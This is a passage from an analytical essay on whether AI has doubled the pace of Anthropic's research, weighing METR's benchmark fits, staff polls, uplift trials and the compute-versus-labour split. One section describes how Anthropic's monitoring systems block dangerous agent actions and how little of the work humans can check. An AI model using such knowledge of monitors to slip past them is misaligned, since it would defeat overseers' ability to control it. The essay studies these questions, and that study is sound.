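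Public data make it hard to dismiss the idea of a poor starting point, because the bend in Anthropic's trend looks so much like the one in OpenAI's. But the 1.4 figure has its own weakness if METR placed other companies' models on Anthropic's index, since that would rely on the thin link between public and internal benchmarks, while a comparison among Claude models can use hundreds of internal tests. The 1.4 figure is better suited to judging whether the world's most capable AI is arriving faster than it used to. Judging whether Anthropic's research has sped up requires Anthropic's own trend, preferably with some allowance for a slow start, which would put the answer between 1.4 and 1.9.

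### What saturation does to the scores

METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The ECI uses harder benchmarks to measure models that score near the maximum on easier ones, which is why Epoch AI describes it as "saturation-proof". This is true only while enough hard benchmarks exist, and fewer and fewer are hard for Anthropic's newest models.

The S-shaped curve makes scores near 100% very hard to interpret. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of ability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 0.7, almost eighteen times as much. The step from 98% to 99% equals about 17 points on the public scale, more than Anthropic used to gain in a year, and one badly written question can make that much difference. Because the fit uses many benchmarks, one bad question has a much smaller effect on a model's overall score, but the problem grows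 as scores on more benchmarks approach 100%.

Saturation probably hides progress more often than it exaggerates it. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, even a perfect model gets only 98%, and the formula rates it as good rather than perfect. In that case the true acceleration is higher than 1.9. But very hard new benchmarks can have the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The first model to do well may then be rated too highly.

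"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress in 2026 as it did in 2024. dprkay raises the possibility that the index tends to produce straight lines however fast models improve, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. If test writers always aim slightly above the best current model, steady growth in scores may partly reflect that habit. Ho and colleagues have one independent check, which is that a model's score on the index rises closely in line with the logarithm of its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Equal steps on the index therefore correspond roughly to equal multiples of task length.

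### From 1.9 to "about twice"

METR's overall estimate also draws on the redacted evidence. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a similar acceleration, 1.97, from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private Risk Report. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the index is only the part of its case it could publish, and that the full case is stronger.

The published estimates vary widely:

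| Acceleration | Who estimated it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.86 or 4.3 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Two possible dates for the bend, with Mythos Preview as the newest model |
| 1.5 or more | Anthropic, September 2026 | Published with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic, Haiku system card | Fewer of the recent unreleased models |
| 1.63 | dprkay | A jump at Mythos Preview along with a change of slope |
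| 1.69 | dprkay | The same, with a ten-week delay before the slope changes |
| 1.4 | METR | Models from all developers |
| 1.9 | METR | Anthropic's models only, with a bend in October 2025 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR | The full range of alternative analyses |

METR's overall figure is about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR describes this as the range its staff would find believable, though Mowshowitz reports it as a confidence interval. It is rightly wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because it has to allow for mistakes in the set-up as well as noise. Its lower end is slightly below the all-developer figure, and its upper end is slightly above the highest figure from the alternative analyses.

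Bot Mutiny lists some of METR's reasons for being so uncertain about the figure. The true figure could be lower if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or if factors other than AI played a larger part. It could be higher if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than METR believes. The factors other than AI matter more to the cause of the acceleration than to its size, since models could be improving twice as fast for any reason. Nearly all benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on them matches progress on the longer, vaguer work people do in their jobs.

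## What Anthropic's researchers said about working with Claude

The interviews and employee surveys are the main public evidence about that longer, vaguer work. METR interviewed about fifteen people, including researchers who could explain what the internal metrics meant, and Lorica notes that the team also reviewed the surveys. Fifteen people are too few to give a reliable average for the company, but they can give a good picture of how AI changes a piece of research, because colleagues who do similar work tend to run into the same delays.

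### From writing code to choosing experiments

The change is easiest to see in coding. In June, Anthropic described engineers who direct and review Claude's code instead of writing their own. That only works if Claude can handle vague requests, and it quickly got better at them. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Engineers might as well have written the code themselves when Claude failed about three times in four, but at the new rate it makes more sense to hand over every task and repair the failures.

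Faster coding changes which experiments researchers run. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some experiments used to go undone because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that with AI people now try far more ideas. This remark is more informative than a count of merged code because it describes research that would not have happened without AI.

It also suggests why the number of experiments can grow faster than the number of discoveries. In an invented example, a researcher has twelve working days and each idea takes two days to implement. The researcher tries the six most promising ideas, each with a 1 in 5 chance of working, and can expect 1.2 successes. With AI, each idea takes half a day, so the researcher can try 24. The extra 18 are ideas that did not seem worth two days, each with a 1 in 20 chance of working, and they add 0.9 expected successes. The researcher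 runs four times as many experiments but can expect only 1.75 times as many discoveries.

All these experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research labour and research compute as inputs that limit each other, so extra ideas are worth little without the chips to test them. A lab that wants to test four times as many ideas has to buy more chips, run smaller tests or let the queue grow.

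More experiments also mean more results to analyse. AI can help with that too, but telling a real improvement from luck gets harder as the number of trials rises. Suppose one useless change in twenty looks good by chance. In twelve days, the researcher in the example tests about five useless changes without AI and about 22 with it. On average, that produces roughly one false lead every 48 days without AI and one every twelve days with it. Ruling out a false lead takes further trials, which use more chip time.

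Someone then has to choose what to try next, and Anthropic considers judgement its models' greatest weakness. Experiments that are easy to run reduce the need for judgement a little, since a researcher who can't decide between two ideas can now test both. They help much less with choosing between research directions that would each take months and a large share of the company's chips.

### Twelve times faster, by emoji vote

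Anthropic's staff put their own speedup far above any outside estimate from the spring or summer. They voted in informal Slack polls by adding emoji reactions, and the average answer in October 2026 was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The way people voted is one reason to treat the results with caution. A reaction takes one click, so people can answer without working out how long their week's tasks would have taken by hand. Slack shows who left each reaction, which may discourage people from giving answers far from everyone else's. People who are enthusiastic about AI are probably more likely to vote. An emoji poll is also cruder than the staff survey that METR had found inadequate in May.

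An average can also be much higher than the typical answer if a few people vote for very large numbers. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had earlier reported a median uplift of 2 but a mean of over 3, according to a thread quoted on LessWrong by the user wunan. If the October votes were as lopsided, the typical answer was at most about 8.

| Period | Who answered | Self-reported gain from AI |
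|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic, about Claude Opus 4.5 | Median of 2, mean of over 3 |
| Spring 2026 | Technical workers in METR's survey | Median of 3 for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value |
| April 2026 | Anthropic staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, about the best internal model | Average of about 12 |

The growth in these figures may be more reliable than their size. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out when one poll is divided by another. The mean answer at Anthropic rose nearly fourfold between late 2025 and October 2026. But the first respondents were heavy users and the last were whoever chose to vote, so the true growth could be higher or lower. People were already sceptical of the first figures. In the LessWrong thread, the writer suspected that they were inflated and observed that,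 if they were accurate, even the most aggressive published scenarios had underestimated progress.

Outsiders can't test the latest figure against their own experience because it concerns a model they have never used. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A researcher who can run many copies of a stronger model may gain much more than a programmer with a subscription.

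A bigger problem is that working faster doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more value. In METR's survey, the median technical worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People do more with AI, but some of the extra work matters less. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 12-fold speedup would mean 5.6 to 8 times as much value. Even the lower figure would be a very large labour uplift. Cotra finds the staff's figure of 12 surprisingly close to the uplift of roughly 10 that a doubling of overall progress might require, but very different figures would also have been plausible on Cotra's reasoning.

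The poll result is also hard to reconcile with an interview in which another researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. If AI had multiplied everyone's useful work many times over in a year, the staff would have had to grow by a similar factor for hiring to contribute as much. The researcher may have been thinking of late 2025, when METR also believes that causes other than AI played a large part. Or the researcher may feel much faster at individual tasks without believing that the company's research output has grown to the same degree.

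Cotra assumes that headcount at AI companies was already growing at a roughly steady rate before AI helped much, and that this growth helped sustain the earlier pace of progress. On that view, hiring explains an acceleration only if the company hired faster than before or hired unusually good people. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. The polls could not have settled this, because they covered each person's own work and not the company's pace.

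### What METR's experiments show about self-reports

METR has direct evidence that people misjudge their own speed. In its early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had sped them up. METR's February account of the follow-up (METR, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer for the original result. The slowdown may therefore have been tiny, but even then, the developers would have misjudged the direction of the effect.

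The slowdown may have happened because people need time to learn a new tool. In a discussion of the trial at AI Engineer's 2025 coding conference, an audience member recalled a Meta presentation on the human effort that goes into each code change. It described a J-shaped curve, in which a tool slows people down before it speeds them up. Anthropic's staff should have been well past that stage by October 2026, and their models were far better, so the slowdown has little bearing on them. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because practice with AI makes people better at using it but doesn't teach them how long the same work would take without it.

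People don't seem to correct the error in hindsight either. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated retrospectively that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's trial was in progress then, and the developers in it were taking longer with AI. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to treat even modest estimates with care. The survey respondents put the figure at 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR found serious anomalies in only 3% of them. Consistency is weak reassurance, because people who share a misconception will also give consistent answers.

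METR began a second trial in August 2025 to try to get a better measurement. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

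METR thinks these figures are probably too low, mainly because more developers refused to join a trial that would make them work without AI. Those who did join also held tasks back. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Such a tenfold saving is close to what Anthropic's employees report, but a trial can't measure it if nobody submits the task. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive.

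Timing the work was difficult too. Developers who used AI agents often did something unrelated while an agent was running, and found it hard to report how long the task had taken. Any attempt to time Anthropic's researchers would have the same problem. If someone supervises five agents for an hour and each completes a task, each task took an hour from start to finish but only twelve minutes of the person's time. The person is five times as fast by the second measure as by the first. Someone voting in a Slack poll could have either measure in mind.

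METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It suggested better designs, such as shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving people a fixed set of tasks so that they can't hold any back. Anthropic could run a version of either with its own staff. Having a random part of a research team work without AI for even a few days would give better evidence than a poll, though the company would now lose a good deal of research in that time.

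The polls are therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's staff find AI very useful and that it became much more useful during 2026. They do not establish that the factor is 12, or even above 5. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 does not depend on them.

### Who directs the work

METR mainly describes AI that helps people do research, with some early signs of more independent work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a more detailed breakdown of how much of the research AI performs. It also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

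The first measurement uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the bottom level AI plays no part, and at the top it works entirely alone. In between, it assists, collaborates or leads. Leading is one level below the top and means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. The share was below 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, and did none of the measured work entirely alone.

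To produce these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much of the work AI did. A separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

Written records avoid some of the problems with polls, since nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. But a model that overestimates Claude's part in one document may well do so in thousands, and a second copy of the same model could share the bias. The records may also omit decisions people make in conversation, which would understate the human share. And 26% of the work may account for much more or much less than 26% of the progress, depending on which tasks Claude leads.

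Claude could also lead a task without having chosen it, for example by planning and running a whole series of experiments to answer a researcher's question. The AI safety experiment that Anthropic described in June worked roughly like this, in that people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. No measured work reached the top of the scale, so people still have some part in all of it, even if they only give the instruction and supervise the result.

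Supervision of the agents' individual actions is mostly automatic. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block or change dangerous ones. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system checks what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers.

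These systems look for dangerous behaviour and do not judge whether the research is good. Engineers and researchers still review the work they ask Claude to do. But with more than a billion decisions a month, they can't check each step, so they control the work largely by setting the task, limiting what the agent may do and examining the results. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which would help to show how well this oversight works.

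### What "signs of life" means

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. This finding is compatible with Claude making highly significant contributions when a researcher guides it, making smaller improvements by itself, or working alone on less important parts of training. It is also compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the research.

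Researchers also told METR that they saw "signs of life", the field's term for the first faint indications that something works. They thought these suggested that important autonomous contributions could come soon. They are well placed to notice such signs because they see failed attempts as well as successful ones. But they can be too optimistic about their own models, just as the developers in METR's trial were about their own speed, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. A single good result from an unattended agent may also be hard to repeat.

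Under Anthropic's strict definition, which requires full autonomy, recursive self-improvement had not happened by October 2026, and METR did not claim that it had. A broader definition requires only that AI do much of the work. Anthropic had at least begun to move toward that, since Claude's share of the work rose steeply in 2026 as the models improved. But people still chose the goals and took part in the work, and neither the interviews nor the index can show that each new model will speed up research by more than the last one did. Todd has extended the trend in the index to a date for near-full automation, but his projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first 26%.

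However, a large speedup does not require full autonomy. If METR is right about the doubling and its main cause, Claude helped double Anthropic's pace while people were still involved in all the measured work.

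## Why METR credits AI with about 80% of the speedup

Claude's role at Anthropic grew between October 2025 and October 2026, but the company also hired staff, adopted new training methods and spent far more on computing power. Any of these changes can make models improve faster, and nobody can rerun the year without AI to measure its effect.

METR credits AI with most of the current speedup, perhaps about 80%. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Brinsa describes the figure as subjective.

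METR's figure of about 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, the simplest reading is that AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace, and that progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old pace. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, AI adds about 0.24 times the old pace, so a high percentage can go with a small effect.

The cause of the speedup also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the dangers of its models. The policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, overall progress must run at twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". So a doubling from hiring or extra chips would not count.

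### Training compute and hiring

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the easiest cause to exclude because compute growth would have had to speed up so much. In Greenblatt's model, training compute supplies only a third of overall progress, so for compute alone to double the overall pace, its growth rate would have to quadruple (2/3 + 1/3 × 4 = 2). Because growth compounds, a company whose training compute used to grow threefold a year would need it to grow 81-fold a year. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from earlier in 2026, puts the share of algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%, which would require the growth rate to rise by a factor of 3.5 or 6. METR saw the training compute for each area of training, and a jump of that size would be hard to miss.

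Hiring is harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and METR does not dismiss it as confidently in its public text. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, found that junior jobs had become a smaller share of the technical positions the company was hiring for. A more experienced workforce could get more done per person without help from AI, which would support the researcher's view.

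But Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which changes in who works at the company can't explain. The output they describe, though, includes merged code, sales and processed contracts, none of which is a discovery about how to train models. People also gain experience while adopting new tools, so some of them would have improved anyway.

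The number of hours that AI agents work also supports crediting AI with most of the speedup. By August, agents that employees were using interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. To add that many hours by hiring, Anthropic would have had to grow to seven times its size. An agent's hour is probably worth much less than a person's, partly because nobody can keep up with what the agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done as one.

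### New methods and a slow start

New training methods are a more serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the speedup. Using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models seems to have doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, and Anthropic may have been late to adopt it. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

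OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. nostalgebraist finds that its trend was roughly straight after the bend, so the new method produced more than a single jump. This matters for the 80% figure because METR believes that causes other than AI had a large effect in late 2025 and a much smaller one by October 2026. If large-scale reinforcement learning was one of those causes, its effect might not have faded within a year. But AI help may have sustained the later part of OpenAI's trend, in which case the method alone would have given a shorter boost.

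Davidson accepts that part of the recent speedup came from research getting easier rather than from more research effort, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. He still attributes most of the speedup to AI's labour. METR had internal data on reinforcement learning, so it could judge this better than outsiders can.

Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would limit AI's share of the speedup. Anthropic's pace rose by 14 points a year at the bend, from about 15 to 29, while the industry's earlier pace was roughly 21. If the whole difference between 15 and 21 reflects a poor spell at Anthropic, then 6 of the 14 extra points are Anthropic catching up with the industry's old pace, and only 8, or 57%, are an acceleration beyond it. AI could still account for 80% of the 14 points, but only if it also caused much of the catching up.

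METR's other explanation for the difference is that rival developers tune their models to benchmarks more. If so, Anthropic had no poor spell to recover from, and this limit does not apply. METR did not publicly choose between the two explanations, but a figure as high as 80% fits the second one better.

### Why the date of the bend is a problem

AI was probably too weak in late 2025 to have doubled Anthropic's pace. Engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as in 2024, which implies a labour uplift of about 1.6 under Kwa's square-root method. With Greenblatt's constants, that uplift makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* has similar figures, with engineers working 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. AI could therefore account for about a fifth of a doubling at that time.

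In METR's main fit, the faster pace nevertheless begins in October 2025 and stays constant for a year. If that is what happened, other causes supplied about four fifths of the extra pace at first and one fifth by the end. Those causes would have had to fade about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. For example, one-time gains from a new method might have run out just as the models became good enough to take over more of the work.

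It seems more plausible that the pace climbed during the year. Other causes would then have produced a modest acceleration in late 2025, and AI would have added to it as the models improved. This fits dprkay's unconfirmed estimate that the pace was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

In Cotra's summary of METR's view, the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but AI is probably the large majority of the reason models are *still* improving at the faster pace. Anthropic redacted METR's arguments for the second claim, along with other passages. Anthropic's staff can see more of the underlying data than almost anyone outside, but they reached no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. So publishing the redacted passages might show readers how METR reached 80% without showing that the figure is right.

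### The compute that METR did not exclude

Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR and wrote an explainer supporting its findings, but he changed his mind after further thought. On November 22, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that METR had ruled out training compute as a cause but not research compute. Six days later, he used this point to challenge the 80% figure directly.

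The argument starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Labour includes the work of both people and AI. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Doubling both doubles the pace, because the exponents add up to 1. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists use to describe how workers and machines together produce goods.

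Both inputs normally grow every year, so only growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration. Cotra and Tadepalli had each calculated the effect of AI's labour assuming that research compute stayed on its trend. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic instead had twice the research compute the trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in how much AI helps.

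Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did go above the trend, because faster researchers make chips more valuable. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, then according to the formula, one more chip adds 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66, times as much to the pace of progress as before. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep buying them until one more is worth only what it used to be. This happens when research compute has also risen by a factor of 2.5, which restores the old ratio of labour to compute. He writes that it would be "crazy" for Anthropic to see its researchers become drastically more productive and not give them more compute.

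When both inputs rise by the same factor, their exponents determine each one's share of the credit, which is 55% for labour and 45% for research compute. (These are shares of the logarithm of the speedup, the usual way to divide credit between causes that multiply.) Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the November 28 post, gives the result. Tadepalli assumes that METR's 80% covers both AI's labour and the extra compute that went with it. AI's own share is then 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and research compute's is 0.45 × 80%, or 36%. The remaining 20% belongs to other causes, as in METR's estimate.

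On this account AI is still the largest single cause of the speedup, but it is no longer responsible for most of it. The labour uplift needed to double overall progress also falls, from about 5.3 if research compute stays on trend to 2.5 if it rises in step. Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 in July.

### Whether Anthropic could have bought that many chips

Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from what a sensible company would do and has no figures for what Anthropic did. Davidson instead assumes that labour accelerated over the past year while the growth of compute did not, and concludes that a shortage of chips has not yet held research back much. If Tadepalli is right, the past year can't show this, because research got extra compute as well as extra labour.

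METR's published statements about compute do not settle the disagreement. According to Barlark, Tadepalli found only two that bear on it: METR excluded training compute, and it saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli explains the second by saying that Anthropic can add research compute when it needs it. Some staff also told METR that compute now limits them and coding no longer does, as one would expect if the company had a strong reason to buy more.

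Public spending figures show how large the change would have to be. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis by Josh You for Epoch AI, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the chips that train models and serve customers. If research compute had also been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow tenfold to end the year at 2.5 times the level that trend predicted. If the company's total compute grew only fourfold, research's share of it would have had to grow 2.5 times, for example from 20% to 50%.

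That is a big shift for a company whose customers want the same chips. Todd estimated in the spring that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year. Moving chips from customers to researchers means giving up some of that revenue, and buying more takes time and may push up the price. Revenue growth also gives the company more money for chips, so its total number of chips may have grown faster than the trend. Still, the full shift looks hard to complete in a year.

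Tadepalli acknowledges that his calculation assumes each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, which he considers probably false. According to Barlark, Tadepalli estimates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of the amount.

Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate compute. For AI to account for 80% of the speedup, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs did not argue over compute allocation every month. But a company that discusses allocation constantly may still be unable to change it quickly, because it has promised capacity to customers and has to wait for new data centres.

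Both thresholds are more favourable to Tadepalli than they seem. Under the formula, they correspond to AI accounting for 80% of the part of the speedup that AI and research compute explain *together*. If other causes account for a fifth of the total speedup, AI's share of the total is 64%. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the adjustment. With a half adjustment, for example, if researchers become four times as productive, the company doubles research compute rather than quadrupling it, as it would under the formula.

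| Adjustment of research compute | AI's labour | Research compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Half | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Just under a third | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| None | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Because customer demand has grown, something like the middle rows seems more likely than either extreme. AI's labour would then account for more than half of the speedup but less than 80%.

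### How much depends on the formula

The exponents are as uncertain here as in Greenblatt's original estimate. If Anthropic made the full adjustment, an exponent of 0.7 on labour would give AI 56% of the speedup, and an exponent of 0.3 would give it 24%. Tadepalli considers a 90 to 10 split in favour of labour, which would give AI 72%, close to METR's figure, but rejects it as implausible.

His reason is that, under the formula, a company that gets the most for its money will spend on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. With exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, it would spend nine dollars on researchers for every dollar on research compute. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, so the true exponent on labour is more likely to be below 0.55 than above it, which would put AI's share below 44%.

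This inference works only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. Good researchers are scarce, and weaker ones are poor substitutes. A company may therefore spend little on researchers because it can't find more good ones, even though another would be worth far more than the salary. Its budget would then understate how much labour matters. Budgets are also getting harder to interpret because AI labour runs on chips. The computing power that runs Claude for a researcher is part of the labour in the formula, but it may appear in a budget as compute.

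The formula also assumes that labour and compute can substitute for each other fairly easily. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could keep up any pace of progress with a single chip. If substitution is harder than that, faster researchers need extra chips more urgently, and a company will buy them even at a high price. Barlark reports that AI's share then stays below 75% even if the cost of extra compute quadruples with each doubling. This change helps Tadepalli's case, so his conclusion does not depend on the equation he borrowed.

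It depends much more on what Anthropic did with its chips. Anthropic has records of this, and the measurements it published in September include a snapshot of how it allocates compute. The snapshot can't show whether research compute began to grow faster after October 2025, but quarterly figures going back to 2024 could, if they separated experiments from training runs.

### Who gets the credit for the extra chips

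METR and Tadepalli may disagree mainly about how to describe what happened. Barlark's charitable reading is that METR credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute because the compute became worth buying only when AI arrived. On that reading, METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% can both be correct.

AI's share of the speedup depends on what a year without AI is assumed to look like. In the earlier case, labour and research compute both rise by a factor of 2.5, and algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If AI had never become useful for research, Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the additional chips, and the whole gain would disappear. If someone took AI away now and left the chips, the pace would fall to about 1.5 times the old one, and about two thirds of the gain would disappear. If Anthropic had the AI but not the additional chips, the pace would be about 1.66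 times the old one, so less than half of the gain would remain. None of these is the single true share, because part of the gain exists only when the company has both AI and the additional chips.

Anthropic would also have bought some of the chips without AI's help in research. A company with fast-growing revenue can afford more experiments, and competition gives it a reason to run them. Even under the most generous rule, only the chips that Anthropic would not otherwise have bought count toward AI's share.

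Which rule to use depends on the question. If the question is whether AI's arrival in the lab changed the speed of progress, the chips that AI made worthwhile should count, since they are part of the change. Anthropic's policy is narrower, because it separates AI's automation of research from an acceleration in compute. Counting the chips as AI's effect would make it easier to conclude that the company had crossed its threshold, and Tadepalli's division would make it harder.

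The narrower rule is also more useful to anyone who wants to slow research down. Tadepalli argues that his result favours restricting research compute, since compute would have supplied a large part of the speedup directly. A company that can't get chips for experiments loses their contribution, even if AI deserves the credit for making them worth buying. If the speedup came almost entirely from AI's labour, limiting those chips might seem to miss the cause.

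## How much faster the researchers themselves must be working

If AI did cause most of the doubling, the labour uplift at Anthropic must be well above two. On November 6, Cotra estimated that it would be about ten. Kwa had put the uplift at 2.5 in July, and Greenblatt at 1.55 in April. Some of the difference is probably real, since the models improved a lot between April and October. But the three estimates also start from different evidence and rest on different assumptions.

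### From a doubling to a factor of ten

Cotra begins with effective compute, in which the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic gains add. Suppose algorithms used to contribute two units of growth a year and training compute one, for a total of three. A doubling means six units a year. If training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute five instead of two, or 2.5 times as much. If each used to contribute one unit, a doubling means four units, and algorithms have to supply three of them, three times as much as before. The general rule is:

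required speedup of algorithmic progress = 2 + (old growth rate of training compute ÷ old growth rate of algorithmic gains)

Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. If research compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the required speedup, so a 2 to 3 times speedup in algorithmic progress requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

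Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

The last step raises the figure from 4–9 to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, but the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

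An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the company's total research input, labour and compute together, used to have to double every year to keep algorithmic progress steady. At 2.5 times the old pace, a year's worth of extra difficulty arrives in about five months, so the input has to grow by a factor of 5.7 a year. The usual growth in staff and chips provides a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 2.8 for AI to provide. Because progress rises only with the square root of labour, labour uplift has to grow eightfold each year. Starting from 6.25, the square of 2.5, the required uplift would pass 10 in under three months and reach 50 after a year.

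Cotra's figure of ten therefore makes sense only if AI began driving the acceleration in recent months. That fits METR's belief that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If AI had caused the whole doubling since October 2025, the uplift today might have to be far higher than any figure the staff report.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Squaring is a convenient choice, and other exponents give very different results. The table applies the exponents Greenblatt thinks possible, along with Cotra's 0.5, to an exact doubling caused entirely by AI. It leaves out the allowance for harder discoveries.

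| Exponent on labour | Uplift needed if training compute used to grow half as fast as algorithmic gains | Uplift needed if they used to grow equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

METR's uncertainty about the acceleration matters just as much. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, Cotra's method with an exponent of 0.5 gives an uplift of about 2 at the bottom of METR's range and 12 to 18 at the top.

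Extra chips would lower all these figures. If Tadepalli is right that research compute rose in step with productivity, no squaring is necessary and an uplift of 2.5 to 3 is enough.

Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling also vary widely. Kwa put it at about 3.5 and Greenblatt at 5.3. In his April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt understood the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about 8. Anthropic had written that month that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would mean about 40 given the fourfold gain in its staff survey. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this, and thought a real fortyfold uplift would much more than double the pace of progress. He suggested that the survey might mostly reflect general impressions, in which case a survey answer of 40 might correspond to a much smaller true uplift.

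### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's note avoids most of this because it starts from the eightfold rise in merged code, which Anthropic counted. Kwa asks how much more research a person must be getting done given that rise, assuming that AI helps only with coding and that coding used to take half the working week.

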